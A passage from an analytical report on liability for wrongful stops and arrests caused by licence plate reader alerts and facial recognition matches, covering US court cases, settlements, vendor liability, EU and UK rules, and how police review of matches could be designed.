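The best-known ruling on plate alerts is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), which arose after police stopped Denise Green at gunpoint. San Francisco trained its officers to read the plate themselves and then confirm that it was wanted before acting on an alert. Officer Esparza, in the car with the camera, asked dispatch to confirm the number but couldn't read the plate. He radioed the alert without saying whether he had seen the plate, and Sergeant Kim assumed that he had. Kim knew that the wanted plate belonged to a grey truck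 and that he was following a burgundy Lexus. He had a clear view of the Lexus's plate while waiting behind it at a red light. He later admitted that reading the whole plate would have left him with no grounds for the stop.

No policy made either man responsible for reading the plate. The trial judge called Kim's assumption a reasonable mistake and ruled against Green without a trial. The appeals court reversed that decision in May 2014 because a jury could find the assumption unreasonable, and it refused to give Kim immunity at that stage. It also said that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself justify a stop, a point the city had not disputed.

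The court added that Kim could reasonably have relied on Esparza if Esparza had checked the plate and got it wrong. A careless check can therefore protect the next officer better than no check. The officer in Sherwood who looked at the picture but misread the last character is probably in a stronger legal position than Kim was, although the driver he stopped was also innocent.

Green could also sue over the guns and handcuffs. The court said that suspicion of car theft doesn't automatically justify such tactics. It found no sign that she was uncooperative or armed, or that a violent crime had just happened or was about to happen. This matters for stale records, where the plate matches and the officer has done everything the visual check requires. He may have good grounds for the stop and still be liable for how he carried it out.

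### Two face matches, two results

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against Kentucky detective Ryan Kilmer go ahead. As ID Tech reported, Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused to give Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

Courts don't put a number on probable cause, but the arithmetic of face searches supports Meredith. The share of returned faces that are right depends on how often the culprit is in the gallery, which a detective seldom knows. In the earlier worked example that share was 73 per cent, which might seem enough for an arrest, but it falls to about 42 per cent if the culprit is in the gallery in only a fifth of searches.

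A warrant normally protects the officer who applied for it. To overcome that protection, the plaintiff has to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, and that the full facts would not have justified the warrant. Meredith saw "good reason" to think the judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified the suspect. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that he had not violated clearly established law. A judge ruling on a request to dismiss a suit has to assume that the complaint is true, so Kilmer may still win.

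Porcha Woodruff's suit got further than this but failed. *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, shows how many people had handled the match. The search returned 73 candidates. An investigator chose Woodruff, an analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The carjacking victim then picked her from a line-up that another detective had prepared with an eight-year-old custody photograph of her. A police captain and a prosecutor approved the warrant request, and a magistrate signed the warrant.

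In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy ruled without a trial in favour of Detective LaShauntia Oliver, who had asked for the search and the warrant and was the only remaining defendant. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Woodruff had not shown that the arrest lacked probable cause, and Oliver had not immediately known of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said that investigators should have looked further and that he planned to appeal.

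The police also had a name to investigate. The victim had told Oliver that the woman was called Trinidad, and the man police caught driving the stolen car had given them the same name. It might have been false, but both people had met her.

The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) describes a brief in which the organisation argued that the bad match had tainted the line-up, so the two together did not amount to probable cause. That is a good argument about evidence, but Woodruff's case still failed. The line-up is the most important difference between her suit and Vizcay Osorio's, since he alleges that Kilmer had only the match. A department that wants to protect its detectives could therefore add a line-up to every face match, though this would do much less to protect innocent lookalikes.

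Each additional approval also makes it harder to hold the detective liable. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Supreme Court treated approval by supervisors and a prosecutor as a sign that officers had acted reasonably in seeking a warrant. Some of the people who give approval can't be held liable themselves, because judges have absolute immunity for signing warrants and prosecutors have it for deciding to bring charges.

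Approvals can also make an error harder to undo. Oliver realised that Woodruff was the wrong woman as soon as she saw her, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman on the video was not. Oliver testified that by then, because of the warrant, the decision to hold Woodruff was "above" her. Oliver told the magistrate about the mistake that day and a prosecutor the next morning, but the charges remained in place until 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

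Officers who serve a warrant can sometimes be liable too. A federal judge in Florida let Jennifer Heath Box sue over her mistaken arrest in 2022, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents her. The judge ruled that officers violate the Constitution if they have plenty of time to verify someone's identity but ignore visible differences from the person in the warrant. That reasoning could help someone like Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the suspect, but it would help less if the person arrested looked like the suspect.

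### When a city is liable

A private employer usually has to pay for what its employees do wrong at work, but under section 1983 a city has to pay only if the plaintiff shows that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, or that it failed to train its officers despite an obvious need. Cities can't claim qualified immunity, so a city may have to pay for a bad policy even if the officer who followed it does not.

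In Green's case, San Francisco had no rule about who should read the plate, and a plaintiff can blame a city for that kind of gap. The Ninth Circuit revived her claim against the city only because the trial judge had rejected it on the ground that nobody had violated her rights. It did not decide whether the missing rule made the city liable.

Angela Lipps makes this kind of claim against Fargo, blaming the missing policy and a lack of training and oversight, TechSpot reported. In Nevada, a casino's system flagged Jason Killinger in September 2023. He alleges that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches because officers lacked proper training, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. If that number is roughly right, it would be strong evidence of a custom, but so far it is only an allegation.

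A written rule that a match is only a lead helps a city defend itself, because the city can argue that the officer broke the rule on his own. The defence weakens if officers regularly break the rule and supervisors do nothing. The Washington Post's review found that several departments had made arrests that violated their own policies, so their records could help future plaintiffs.

Such claims usually settle before a judge decides whether the police department's policy was adequate. Michael Oliver's suit against Detroit, which did not involve Detective Oliver, ended this way after almost four years. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, he alleged that the department had inadequate policies and training. The defendants replied that an eyewitness had identified him, that the warrant was valid on its face, that the detective had not personally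 arrested him and that Oliver had not proved any harmful city policy. They later withdrew their request for a ruling without a trial and paid him $110,000.

| Plaintiff | What prompted the stop or arrest | Sum | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise Green | Plate alert | $495,000 (reported) | Settled with San Francisco, 2015 |
| Family in Aurora | Plate alert | $1.9 million | Settled, 2024 |
| Michael Oliver | Face match | $110,000 | Settled with Detroit, 2024 |
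| Robert Williams | Face match | $300,000 | Settled with Detroit, 2024 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Face match | Sought $25 million | Lost in 2025; planned to appeal |
| Angela Lipps | Face match | Seeks $10 million plus punitive damages | Open |
| Robert Dillon | Face match | Not included here | Open |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Face match | Not included here | Open |

The Aurora sum comes from an Associated Press headline cited by the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law. The figures for Williams and for Woodruff's claim are in the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*.

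The payments have little to do with time in custody. Oliver spent more than two days in jail and got about a third of what Williams got for 30 hours. The largest settlement followed a roadside stop where police held children at gunpoint. A plaintiff's chance of being paid also depends on when the case settles. Woodruff's lawyer told Insurance Journal that Detroit offered to settle before Levy's ruling, but the two sides could not agree. Woodruff had already agreed to drop the city from the suit, so no defendant was liable to her once the detective won.

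In the US, taxpayers fund nearly all payments to plaintiffs in civil rights cases against police, even when an officer loses the case. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) examined these cases in 44 large jurisdictions over six years and found that officers paid about 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs received. An officer who skips a check risks discipline and embarrassment, but seldom has to pay damages himself.

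### Suits against vendors

In *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), Robert Dillon first sued the city, two officers and two sheriffs. One of the sheriffs was Bob Gualtieri of Pinellas County, whose office runs Florida's face search system. The *First Amended Complaint* no longer names him as a defendant, and neither version names the software vendor. Woodruff, Oliver, Lipps and Vizcay Osorio didn't sue a vendor either.

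One exception is *Smith v. Flock Safety*, which the Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law cite in their brief. A federal court in Ohio issued a decision in the case in April 2024. The plaintiff appears to be Michael Smith, whom police detained over a missing child they had already found. The case shows that people can sue a vendor over an alert, but it doesn't show that they can win.

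Lawyers have practical reasons to leave vendors out of these lawsuits. Section 1983 applies to people who exercise government power, which a company doesn't normally do by selling software. Suing the vendor therefore means proving a second, harder case under state law. A plaintiff who wins under Section 1983 can also recover lawyer's fees, whereas in an ordinary injury suit each side usually pays its own.

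Vendors do pay when the law lets people who are not their customers sue them directly. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent. In 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of such claims that gave the plaintiffs a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, worth an estimated $51.75 million. The settlement is worth over 170 times what Detroit paid Williams, but it compensates people for having their faces in the gallery, and the plaintiffs did not have to show that a search had gone wrong.

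### How a product liability claim would go

An innocent man jailed for a week after a false match would face several obstacles if he sued the software's maker under US product liability law. The vendor's disclaimer is one of them, but not the biggest.

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app. If a court treats face search software as a service or as information, the man would have to prove negligence instead.

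The plaintiff must next show a defect, usually by pointing to a safer design the maker could reasonably have used. A face search that returns a lookalike has done what it was built to do, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the defect lies in the match threshold, the lack of a warning about a poor image, or the way the screen presents a candidate. A driver has an easier argument against a plate reader that gave no warning when the car's make and colour didn't match the record.

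The harm from a false match may also fall outside product liability law, which developed around physical injuries and damaged property. A police dog's bite is a physical injury, but a week in jail and a lost job may not be enough on their own to support a claim.

The vendor's best defence is probably superseding cause, which applies when someone else's later act is so independent or unexpected that the law treats it as the real cause of the harm. The vendor would argue that it told the detective to investigate and that he chose to make an arrest without doing so. But courts are less willing to accept this defence when the later act was foreseeable. A vendor that orders every customer to verify its results has foreseen that some won't, and after 15 publicly known arrests it is hard to argue that another was unforeseeable.

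A vendor could also argue that the police are sophisticated users, professionals who already know a product's dangers and don't need a warning. Police know that matches can be wrong, but they may not know how much more often that happens with a blurred picture or a gallery of millions of images. The defence applies to claims that the warning was inadequate, but usually not to claims that the product was badly designed.

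Under the related learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. Courts have mostly confined this to medicines and medical devices. Extending it to face searches would be hard to justify, because a doctor has years of training and examines the patient, while a detective may never have learned how to compare faces and may not meet the suspect until the arrest.

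The disclaimer would hardly help the vendor against this plaintiff, who never agreed to it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of product liability law (1998), which many courts follow, rejects disclaimers as a defense to otherwise valid claims for harm to people. But the duty to verify would still help the vendor as evidence that it had warned the police and that the detective was at fault.

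The city has fewer arguments against the vendor because it agreed to the contract, and in most states the economic loss rule stops a buyer from suing the seller in negligence over purely financial losses. If the city pays the man $300,000, it can usually recover from the vendor only what the contract allows.

### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles some of these questions in the injured person's favour. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online.

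A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. Its liability also isn't reduced if someone else, such as a careless police officer, helped cause the damage, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the officer or the officer's employer. The directive's preamble adds that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult.

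These provisions would remove much of the legal protection manufacturers get from telling customers to verify every match. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Its preamble excludes claims based purely on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A driver bitten by a police dog after a plate was misread could have a claim against the manufacturer. Someone held overnight in a cell after a false face match would need a medical diagnosis of psychological harm, and would also have to persuade the court that software which returned a lookalike was defective.

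### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of a moral crumple zone from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people blamed the operators and pilots although the design of the automation had limited their control. In the Air France crash, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over in a confusing situation.

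The shop workers at Rite Aid fit this description well, because they had to act on alerts without having learned how to compare faces. An officer following a car at night fits it in part. Kim does not fit it, because he only had to read a licence plate at a red light.

Blame and losses also fall on different people. Detective Oliver was the last defendant in a case that six other people had reviewed or approved, which looks like a crumple zone, but she won. Officers who lose rarely pay the damages themselves. The person arrested, who was never part of the system, often bears the most uncompensated harm.

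In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such software. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed software seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. The experiments on face matching support the first point for checks that consist of comparing two photographs. They don't show that detectives can't make other checks, such as phoning an employer, and Roseville's staff did catch their misreads. The second point holds up better, since Detroit's capital-letter warning made its use of face recognition look safer than it was.

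*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, distinguishes several roles a person may have in an automated decision, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, making the decision seem legitimate and taking responsibility for it. It criticises lawmakers for often requiring a human without choosing between these roles, which have different requirements. To correct a match, a person needs time, training and the power to reject it, but to take responsibility for it they need only be named on a form. A rule that a human must verify every match can therefore make someone responsible for errors without enabling them to correct those errors.

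### What happens when the vendor pays for none of the harm

Suppose a vendor's software leads to 20 wrongful arrests a year among all its customers, and each does $300,000 worth of harm. The vendor can reduce the number by spending more on accuracy, but each extra million achieves less than the last. If it pays a share s of the harm, it will choose the spending x that minimises

vendor's cost = x + s × $300,000 × (wrongful arrests at that level of spending)

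These figures are illustrative.

| Spending on accuracy | Wrongful arrests | Harm | Spending plus harm | Vendor's cost if it pays no harm | Vendor's cost if it pays half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | $6.0m | $6.0m | $0 | $3.0m |
| $1m | 10 | $3.0m | $4.0m | $1.0m | $2.5m |
| $2m | 6 | $1.8m | $3.8m | $2.0m | $2.9m |
| $3m | 4 | $1.2m | $4.2m | $3.0m | $3.6m |

Society's total cost is lowest if the vendor spends $2 million to prevent errors. A vendor that pays for none of the harm does best by spending nothing, which raises the total cost by $2.2 million a year. If it had to pay for half the harm, it would spend $1 million, and the total cost would be $200,000 a year above the minimum. Partial liability can therefore give the vendor a good reason to prevent errors.

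Vendors spend money on accuracy because they compete for the top places in NIST's tests. But those tests don't include the human reviewer, and a vendor with nothing at stake in an arrest has less reason to invest in warnings, screen design and other features that would help a tired detective reject a lookalike.

### Can customers put this right?

In theory, the vendor's liability shouldn't matter, because the cities that pay for wrongful arrests can demand better software. In the example, they would pay an extra $2 million a year to avoid $4.2 million in harm. Large customers such as Los Angeles have already won promises about data.

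This works only if cities bear the full cost of the errors and can tell which software is more accurate in their own use, which few can. Suppose only one victim in four gets compensation. The cities' bill for 20 wrongful arrests is then $1.5 million, and spending $1 million on accuracy would save them only $750,000, so even a perfectly informed city would not buy the better software. The victims would want it, but nobody consults them when the city negotiates its contract.

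Vendors also face some reputational pressure, because they can lose customers when users misuse their systems. The Institute for Justice database of plate reader abuse records that Chandler, Arizona, cancelled its contract with Flock after an employee allegedly misused the data. The police in Lufkin, Texas, disabled all their Flock cameras after the arrest of an officer accused of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew.

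Headlines are a poor guide to accuracy, though, since few of the incidents in the database involve errors. Bad publicity can also hurt the wrong company. This may have happened when Los Angeles let its agreement with Flock lapse after reports of false alerts that came from Axon's cameras.

The strongest reply is that the police can prevent a wrongful arrest more cheaply than the vendor can. Suppose the customers of the earlier vendor that spends nothing on accuracy investigate 5,000 accepted matches a year. Corroborating each one at $200 would cost $1 million. If that caught four errors in five, wrongful arrests would fall from 20 to four, and the total cost, including the remaining arrests, would be $2.2 million, compared with the $3.8 million the vendor could achieve alone. Spending another $1 million on accuracy to halve the remaining arrests would then save only $600,000, so it wouldn't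 be worth buying.

In searches after a crime, where detectives have time, the police should carry most of the responsibility. The vendor should still make cheap improvements. A clearer warning that cost $50,000 would save $300,000 if it prevented one of the four remaining arrests. The calculation changes at the roadside, because an officer following a car has no time to do $200 worth of investigation and can't make the software show that an alert is only a partial match.

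### Is "liability shield" the right phrase?

The contract between a vendor and its customer leaves the customer to bear nearly all the cost of an ordinary false match. Clearview caps its liability at one year's fees, which would cover less than 4 per cent of a settlement like Williams's, even if North Port could establish a claim.

The phrase overstates the law when it suggests that these terms stop an injured person from suing the vendor. The vendor is protected mainly because that person would find it hard to prove that the product was defective, that the law recognises the kind of harm suffered, and that the defect caused the harm despite the officer's mistake. The officer's duty to verify the match helps the vendor dispute causation, but a court could decide that both were at fault. So few people have tried to sue that nobody knows how often they would succeed.

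Cities also use policy wording to try to limit liability. The Kentucky League of Cities, an association of city governments, publishes a template for police policies on face recognition. *Facial Recognition* (2023) opens by stating that it "does not enlarge an employee's civil liability in any way" and creates no higher duty of care. The revised version (Kentucky League of Cities, 2025) states that a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. A city that adopts the template orders its officers to follow the policy but tries to prevent the people they arrest from using it against the officers.

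A claim under section 1983 rests on the Constitution, not on department policy. Breaking a department's rule doesn't by itself violate anyone's constitutional rights, but the rule can help show what a reasonable officer should have known. Vizcay Osorio's complaint cites the Florence police policy on face matches, and the suit against Kilmer is going ahead.

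## Rules and procedures meant to make the check work

Florence's policy on face matches may help decide Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit, but such policies are meant to prevent the arrest. Current rules range from a printed warning to a requirement that police have other evidence before showing a witness the suspect's photograph. Many of these rules would have made little difference in the known wrongful arrests.

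### What the rules demand

A warning label is the least a rule can require. The ACLU of Maryland pointed out in a letter about police policy that in most known wrongful arrests, police had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway.

Seven US states forbid police to arrest someone solely on the basis of a facial recognition match. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, objects that police can still rely on the match for nearly all of their case. A detective can satisfy the rule with a line-up, which may only repeat the software's mistake.

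The table shows the main state rules on face searches at the end of 2024, as Laperruque sorts them.

| What the law demands | States | Effect on false matches |
|---|---|---|
| A warrant, court order or probable cause for the search | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah | Little, because it comes before the match |
| Searches only for serious crimes | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont | Fewer searches, so fewer false matches |
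| No arrest on a match alone | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington | Depends on what counts as other evidence |
| Notice to the defendant | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington | Exposes errors after the arrest |
| Testing and accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia | Depends on whether the tests include reviewers |

Laperruque counts 15 states with some limits on face recognition, including two that restrict only its use with police body cameras. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions. The totals probably differ because New Jersey's rule comes from a court and because people disagree about which laws to count.

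Laperruque favours requiring a warrant for the search itself. He argues that this would rarely obstruct police, because a picture of someone committing a crime already gives them probable cause to identify that person. The rule would therefore protect protesters and bystanders well, but would do little for people who merely look like the suspect. A judge could properly have approved the search that led police to Robert Williams, since the man in the picture was stealing watches. Limiting searches to serious crimes would have protected more of the people wrongly arrested, many of whom police suspected of theft or fraud.

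Disclosure to the defence may shorten the time an innocent person spends in jail, though it can't prevent the arrest. In June 2026 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Miles* that prosecutors must identify the face recognition tools they used and explain how they used them (Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*). Police had used a face search to identify Tybear Miles as a suspect in a 2021 killing, according to EPIC, a privacy group that supported his request for disclosure. In Florida, police never told Willie Lynch that the software had given his match only one star. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he hadn't shown that knowing this would probably have changed the result.

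The defence also needs this information early, because a defendant who pleads guilty may never learn how police found him. Lesley writes that Nijeer Parks considered a plea deal although he was innocent.

None of the state rules Laperruque lists makes police report how often their matches turn out to be wrong.

### The Detroit settlement

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024. The city paid him and promised not to weaken its new rules on face searches and line-ups for four years, and a federal judge can enforce that promise. The terms appear in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

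Officers may request a facial recognition search only for a violent crime or a serious home invasion, and the examiner must reject an unsuitable picture before searching. If the examiner finds a candidate, a second examiner and a supervisor must also approve the match.

The detective then receives a report warning that any result "will always be false" if the suspect has no photograph in the database, which is more useful than most such warnings. The report must show the original probe image beside any edited version and list faults such as poor light. It must also give the number of other photographs of the candidate in the database. That number can help because a candidate who has ten photographs there but matched on only one may resemble the culprit only in that picture. The detective must attach the report to any warrant application so that the judge sees it too.

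Detroit police can no longer seek a warrant based only on a match and a line-up; they also need independent and reliable evidence. Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing, a rule the department had already adopted in August 2023, soon after Porcha Woodruff sued.

The line-up rules address what Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, called using a computer "to create a rigged lineup" (Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024)). A supervisor must now confirm that police have other reliable evidence against the suspect before a witness sees his photograph. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's, and police can't use the photograph that the software found. The witness must have seen the culprit in person. The witness who picked out Williams had not been in the shop during the theft, according to BridgeDetroit.

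Police must also show the photographs one at a time. The ACLU (2024) explains that witnesses who see them all together may pick whoever looks most like the culprit. The evidence for this rule is mixed, because people in Naser and colleagues' experiment did worse with photographs shown one at a time than with a grid, although they were searching lists of 50, not six. Keeping the suspect's identity from the officer is easier to defend, because an officer who doesn't know which photograph is the suspect's can't steer a witness towards it. In Christopher Gatlin's case, an officer steered a witness towards his photograph.

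Under these rules, police would have needed more evidence to arrest Williams, Woodruff, Gatlin or Robert Dillon. But the rules don't specify how strong that evidence must be. The approval form has boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone records, social media and witness statements. Evidence helps only if it would probably be absent for an innocent lookalike. A phone signal from the shop at the time of the theft is therefore much stronger evidence than a Detroit address, which many people in a gallery of local custody photographs would have.

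The settlement also required training for detectives and a review of every case since February 2017 in which a face match preceded an arrest or warrant. If police had relied only on the match, or only on the match and a line-up, they had to notify the prosecutor. The review covered cases up to August 2023. It could show how often Detroit police skipped corroboration, but the settlement didn't require the city to publish it. In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the review was complete but could not immediately supply a summary.

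### Did it work?

Detroit police ran 115 face searches in 2020, about 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. About 60 per cent of the 2020 searches produced a possible match. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) shows that only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead and that none broke the department's policy.

The department attributes the fall to the stricter rules, which is plausible, especially since officers can be fired for breaking them. But the written-approval rule came ten months before the settlement, so the settlement may not explain all of the fall. The lower share of leads is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only nine searches. Examiners may have become more cautious, or detectives may now save the tool for difficult pictures.

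The clearest benefit so far comes from searching less often, and these figures don't show that the remaining checks work better. BridgeDetroit lists three wrongful arrests in the city from 2019 to early 2023. If Detroit ran roughly 100 searches a year in that period, that is about one known wrongful arrest for every 140 searches. At the same rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have produced about 0.3 wrongful arrests, so having none since then would be almost no evidence that the checks had improved.

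### Plate reader laws

State laws on plate readers mostly concern data. By March 2026, when Washington's legislature passed its first such law, at least 23 other states had regulated the cameras (GovTech, 2026). In 2025, legislators in at least 16 states introduced bills, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted them, and California's governor vetoed one (Royal Examiner, *Virginia is 1 of Just 3 States That Passed License Plate Reader*). A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 restricts how police and other public agencies use the readers and their data (Chen, 2026, *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*).

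To prevent wrongful stops, Oregon's law also requires officers to visually confirm a plate before they stop a car, and it requires agencies to log who searched the data and why, according to Hoodline's *Oregon Slaps New Limits on Plate Spies* (2026). The visual check should catch most misreads but not outdated records. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1516* (2026) defines alerts to include those based on a car's appearance, and checking the plate does little to verify them.

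The Oregon law lets people sue vendors that sell plate data or use it improperly (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). This new right protects drivers' privacy but doesn't cover a driver whom police hold at gunpoint because the software misread his plate.

In Washington, an alert alone no longer justifies a stop. PolicyRisk's *Washington SB 6002* summarises the law as requiring officers both to confirm the alert and to have independent reasonable suspicion. A companion bill that failed in the state legislature would have accepted either independent suspicion or visual confirmation. If officers must have both, they will stop fewer innocent drivers but let more stolen cars go, because someone driving a stolen car carefully may give them no other reason for a stop.

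Washington agencies must also register their licence plate reader systems with the state. The head of the agency certifies on the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's form, *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) System Registration*, that the agency has a policy and a documented training process. This makes the agency head answerable for the training but does not measure whether it works.

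A bill in the Arizona Legislature would require officers to check an alert against a central police database "if practicable". The check would catch an entry that another agency had deleted since the camera last updated its hot list, but not one that the agency had forgotten to delete, because that entry would still be in the database.

### What British and European law make of the human check

South Wales Police defended its live face recognition in court partly by arguing that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on an alert. The trial-level court called the operator's review "an important failsafe", but the Court of Appeal rejected the police's argument in August 2020 in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

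The case concerned the legal duty of British public bodies to consider whether what they do might discriminate. Ed Bridges, a campaigner from Cardiff, argued that the force had never properly investigated whether its software was biased. The judges agreed, and said that having a person review each alert did not meet the duty to investigate before using the software. They also said that "human beings can also make mistakes", and cited the warnings that judges give juries about identifying strangers.

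By the force's own count, 82 of 290 alerts were right and 208 were wrong. An officer looked at the sex and ethnicity of the people who had set off the alerts and saw no bias. But he didn't know who had walked past without setting one off, so he couldn't work out whether any group had a higher error rate.

The vendor had refused to release details of its training data because they were commercially sensitive. The court said the refusal might be understandable but didn't excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. A British police force therefore can't rely on the vendor's assurances about bias or on its own operators' vigilance. It needs to test the software or have someone else test it, as the Metropolitan Police later did with the National Physical Laboratory. The court did not decide how well the operators checked alerts, or whether their check was useful for other purposes.

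Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and stay aware of automation bias. This makes vendors partly responsible for the check, whereas Clearview's contract leaves it to the customer. Awareness alone may not achieve much, though, since the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study often followed wrong labels even after being warned about them.

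For systems that identify people remotely, Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks.

This rule doesn't apply to one-to-one checks that someone is who they claim to be, such as at a passport gate. EU or national law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities by declaring the rule disproportionate. A country could therefore let police skip the two-person check, even though their mistakes can put people in jail. A separate article would still forbid police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match from recorded footage.

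The rule isn't in force yet. The EU postponed the high-risk duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the original proposal included human oversight among the duties to be postponed.

### Why a second look at the same face adds so little

Both Detroit and the EU rely partly on a second reviewer. Suppose each reviewer accepts 40 per cent of the wrong faces the software returns. If their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers who both had to agree would accept only 16 per cent.

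Some wrong faces are harder to reject than others. Suppose that 40 out of 100 wrong faces are close lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts 85 per cent of the time, and the other 60 are easy to reject, which each accepts 10 per cent of the time. One reviewer would accept 34 lookalikes and 6 easy faces, or 40 in all. A second reviewer would reject nearly all of the 6 easy faces but few of the 34 lookalikes.

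| Reviewers who must all agree | Wrong faces accepted if mistakes are unrelated | Wrong faces accepted if some faces fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 40 |
| Two | 16 | about 30 |
| Three | about 6 | about 25 |

The right-hand column assumes that the reviewers never discuss the case or see each other's answers. Their mistakes still coincide because they are looking at the same two photographs. A phone call to the suspect's employer can catch some of those mistakes, because an alibi doesn't depend on how much he looks like the culprit. If such calls cleared four in five innocent suspects, one reviewer and a phone call would miss eight of the 100 wrong faces, far fewer than three reviewers would.

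The FBI made a mistake of this kind in 2004, after a search of its fingerprint database linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a print on a bag connected with the Madrid train bombings. Three FBI examiners and an expert appointed by the court at the defence's request agreed on the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later blamed the mistake partly on the unusual similarity of the prints, which a search of a huge database is likely to turn up. The examiner who verified the match also knew that a colleague had already made it.

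Howard and colleagues' volunteers were more willing to accept a match when they believed another person had already accepted it. Detroit's policy requires a second examiner but doesn't keep the first examiner's conclusion from the second. Withholding it would remove that influence, though the two faces would still look alike.

A department could give the second reviewer the whole candidate list without revealing the first reviewer's choice, or sometimes remove that candidate from the list. The main drawbacks are that this takes more staff time and misses some culprits. If each reviewer accepts 90 per cent of correct matches and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers who must agree will accept only 81 per cent.

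### Changing what the reviewer sees

Reviewers could compare the faces before they see the software's score. This is meant to make them defer less to the software and costs almost nothing, but the benefit may be small, because scores made little difference in the experiments by Stewart and Kukucka and by Naser and colleagues. Reviewers would also still know that the software chose the candidate.

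A better procedure would have the reviewer write down the features visible in the probe image (the shape of an ear, a scar, the hairline) before looking at any candidate, and then explain each difference. Jennifer Coulson, the Michigan examiner who chose Williams, emphasised the features that matched, and a list written in advance might have drawn her attention to the ones that didn't. The idea comes mostly from work on fingerprints, so its effect on face matching is uncertain. The list takes a few minutes to write and gives a court something to examine later, but it won't help much when the picture is too poor to show detail.

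Reviewers should also know as little as possible about the case. In the experiments Stewart and Kukucka describe, a criminal record or news of a confession seemed to sway people's judgments. Detroit's procedure is weak on this point because the examiner must record the crime and the pictured person's suspected role in it before searching. The report form also has space for the candidate's aliases, social media accounts and custody status.

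Some of those details can rule a candidate out. A man who was in prison at the time of the crime can't have committed it, so somebody has to check. The solution is to have one person compare the faces and another then look for facts that exclude the candidate. This is easy in a city with a dedicated unit, but in a small town the detective may be the only person available. Two small departments could compare faces for each other, though this would add some delay.

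### Measuring the reviewers

Detroit's nine searches don't show how good its examiners are. A department could measure this by mixing searches that have no correct match into its real ones. For example, it could search its custody database using photographs of volunteer officers who have never been arrested. Every face the software returned would be a lookalike, so an examiner who accepted one would be making a mistake.

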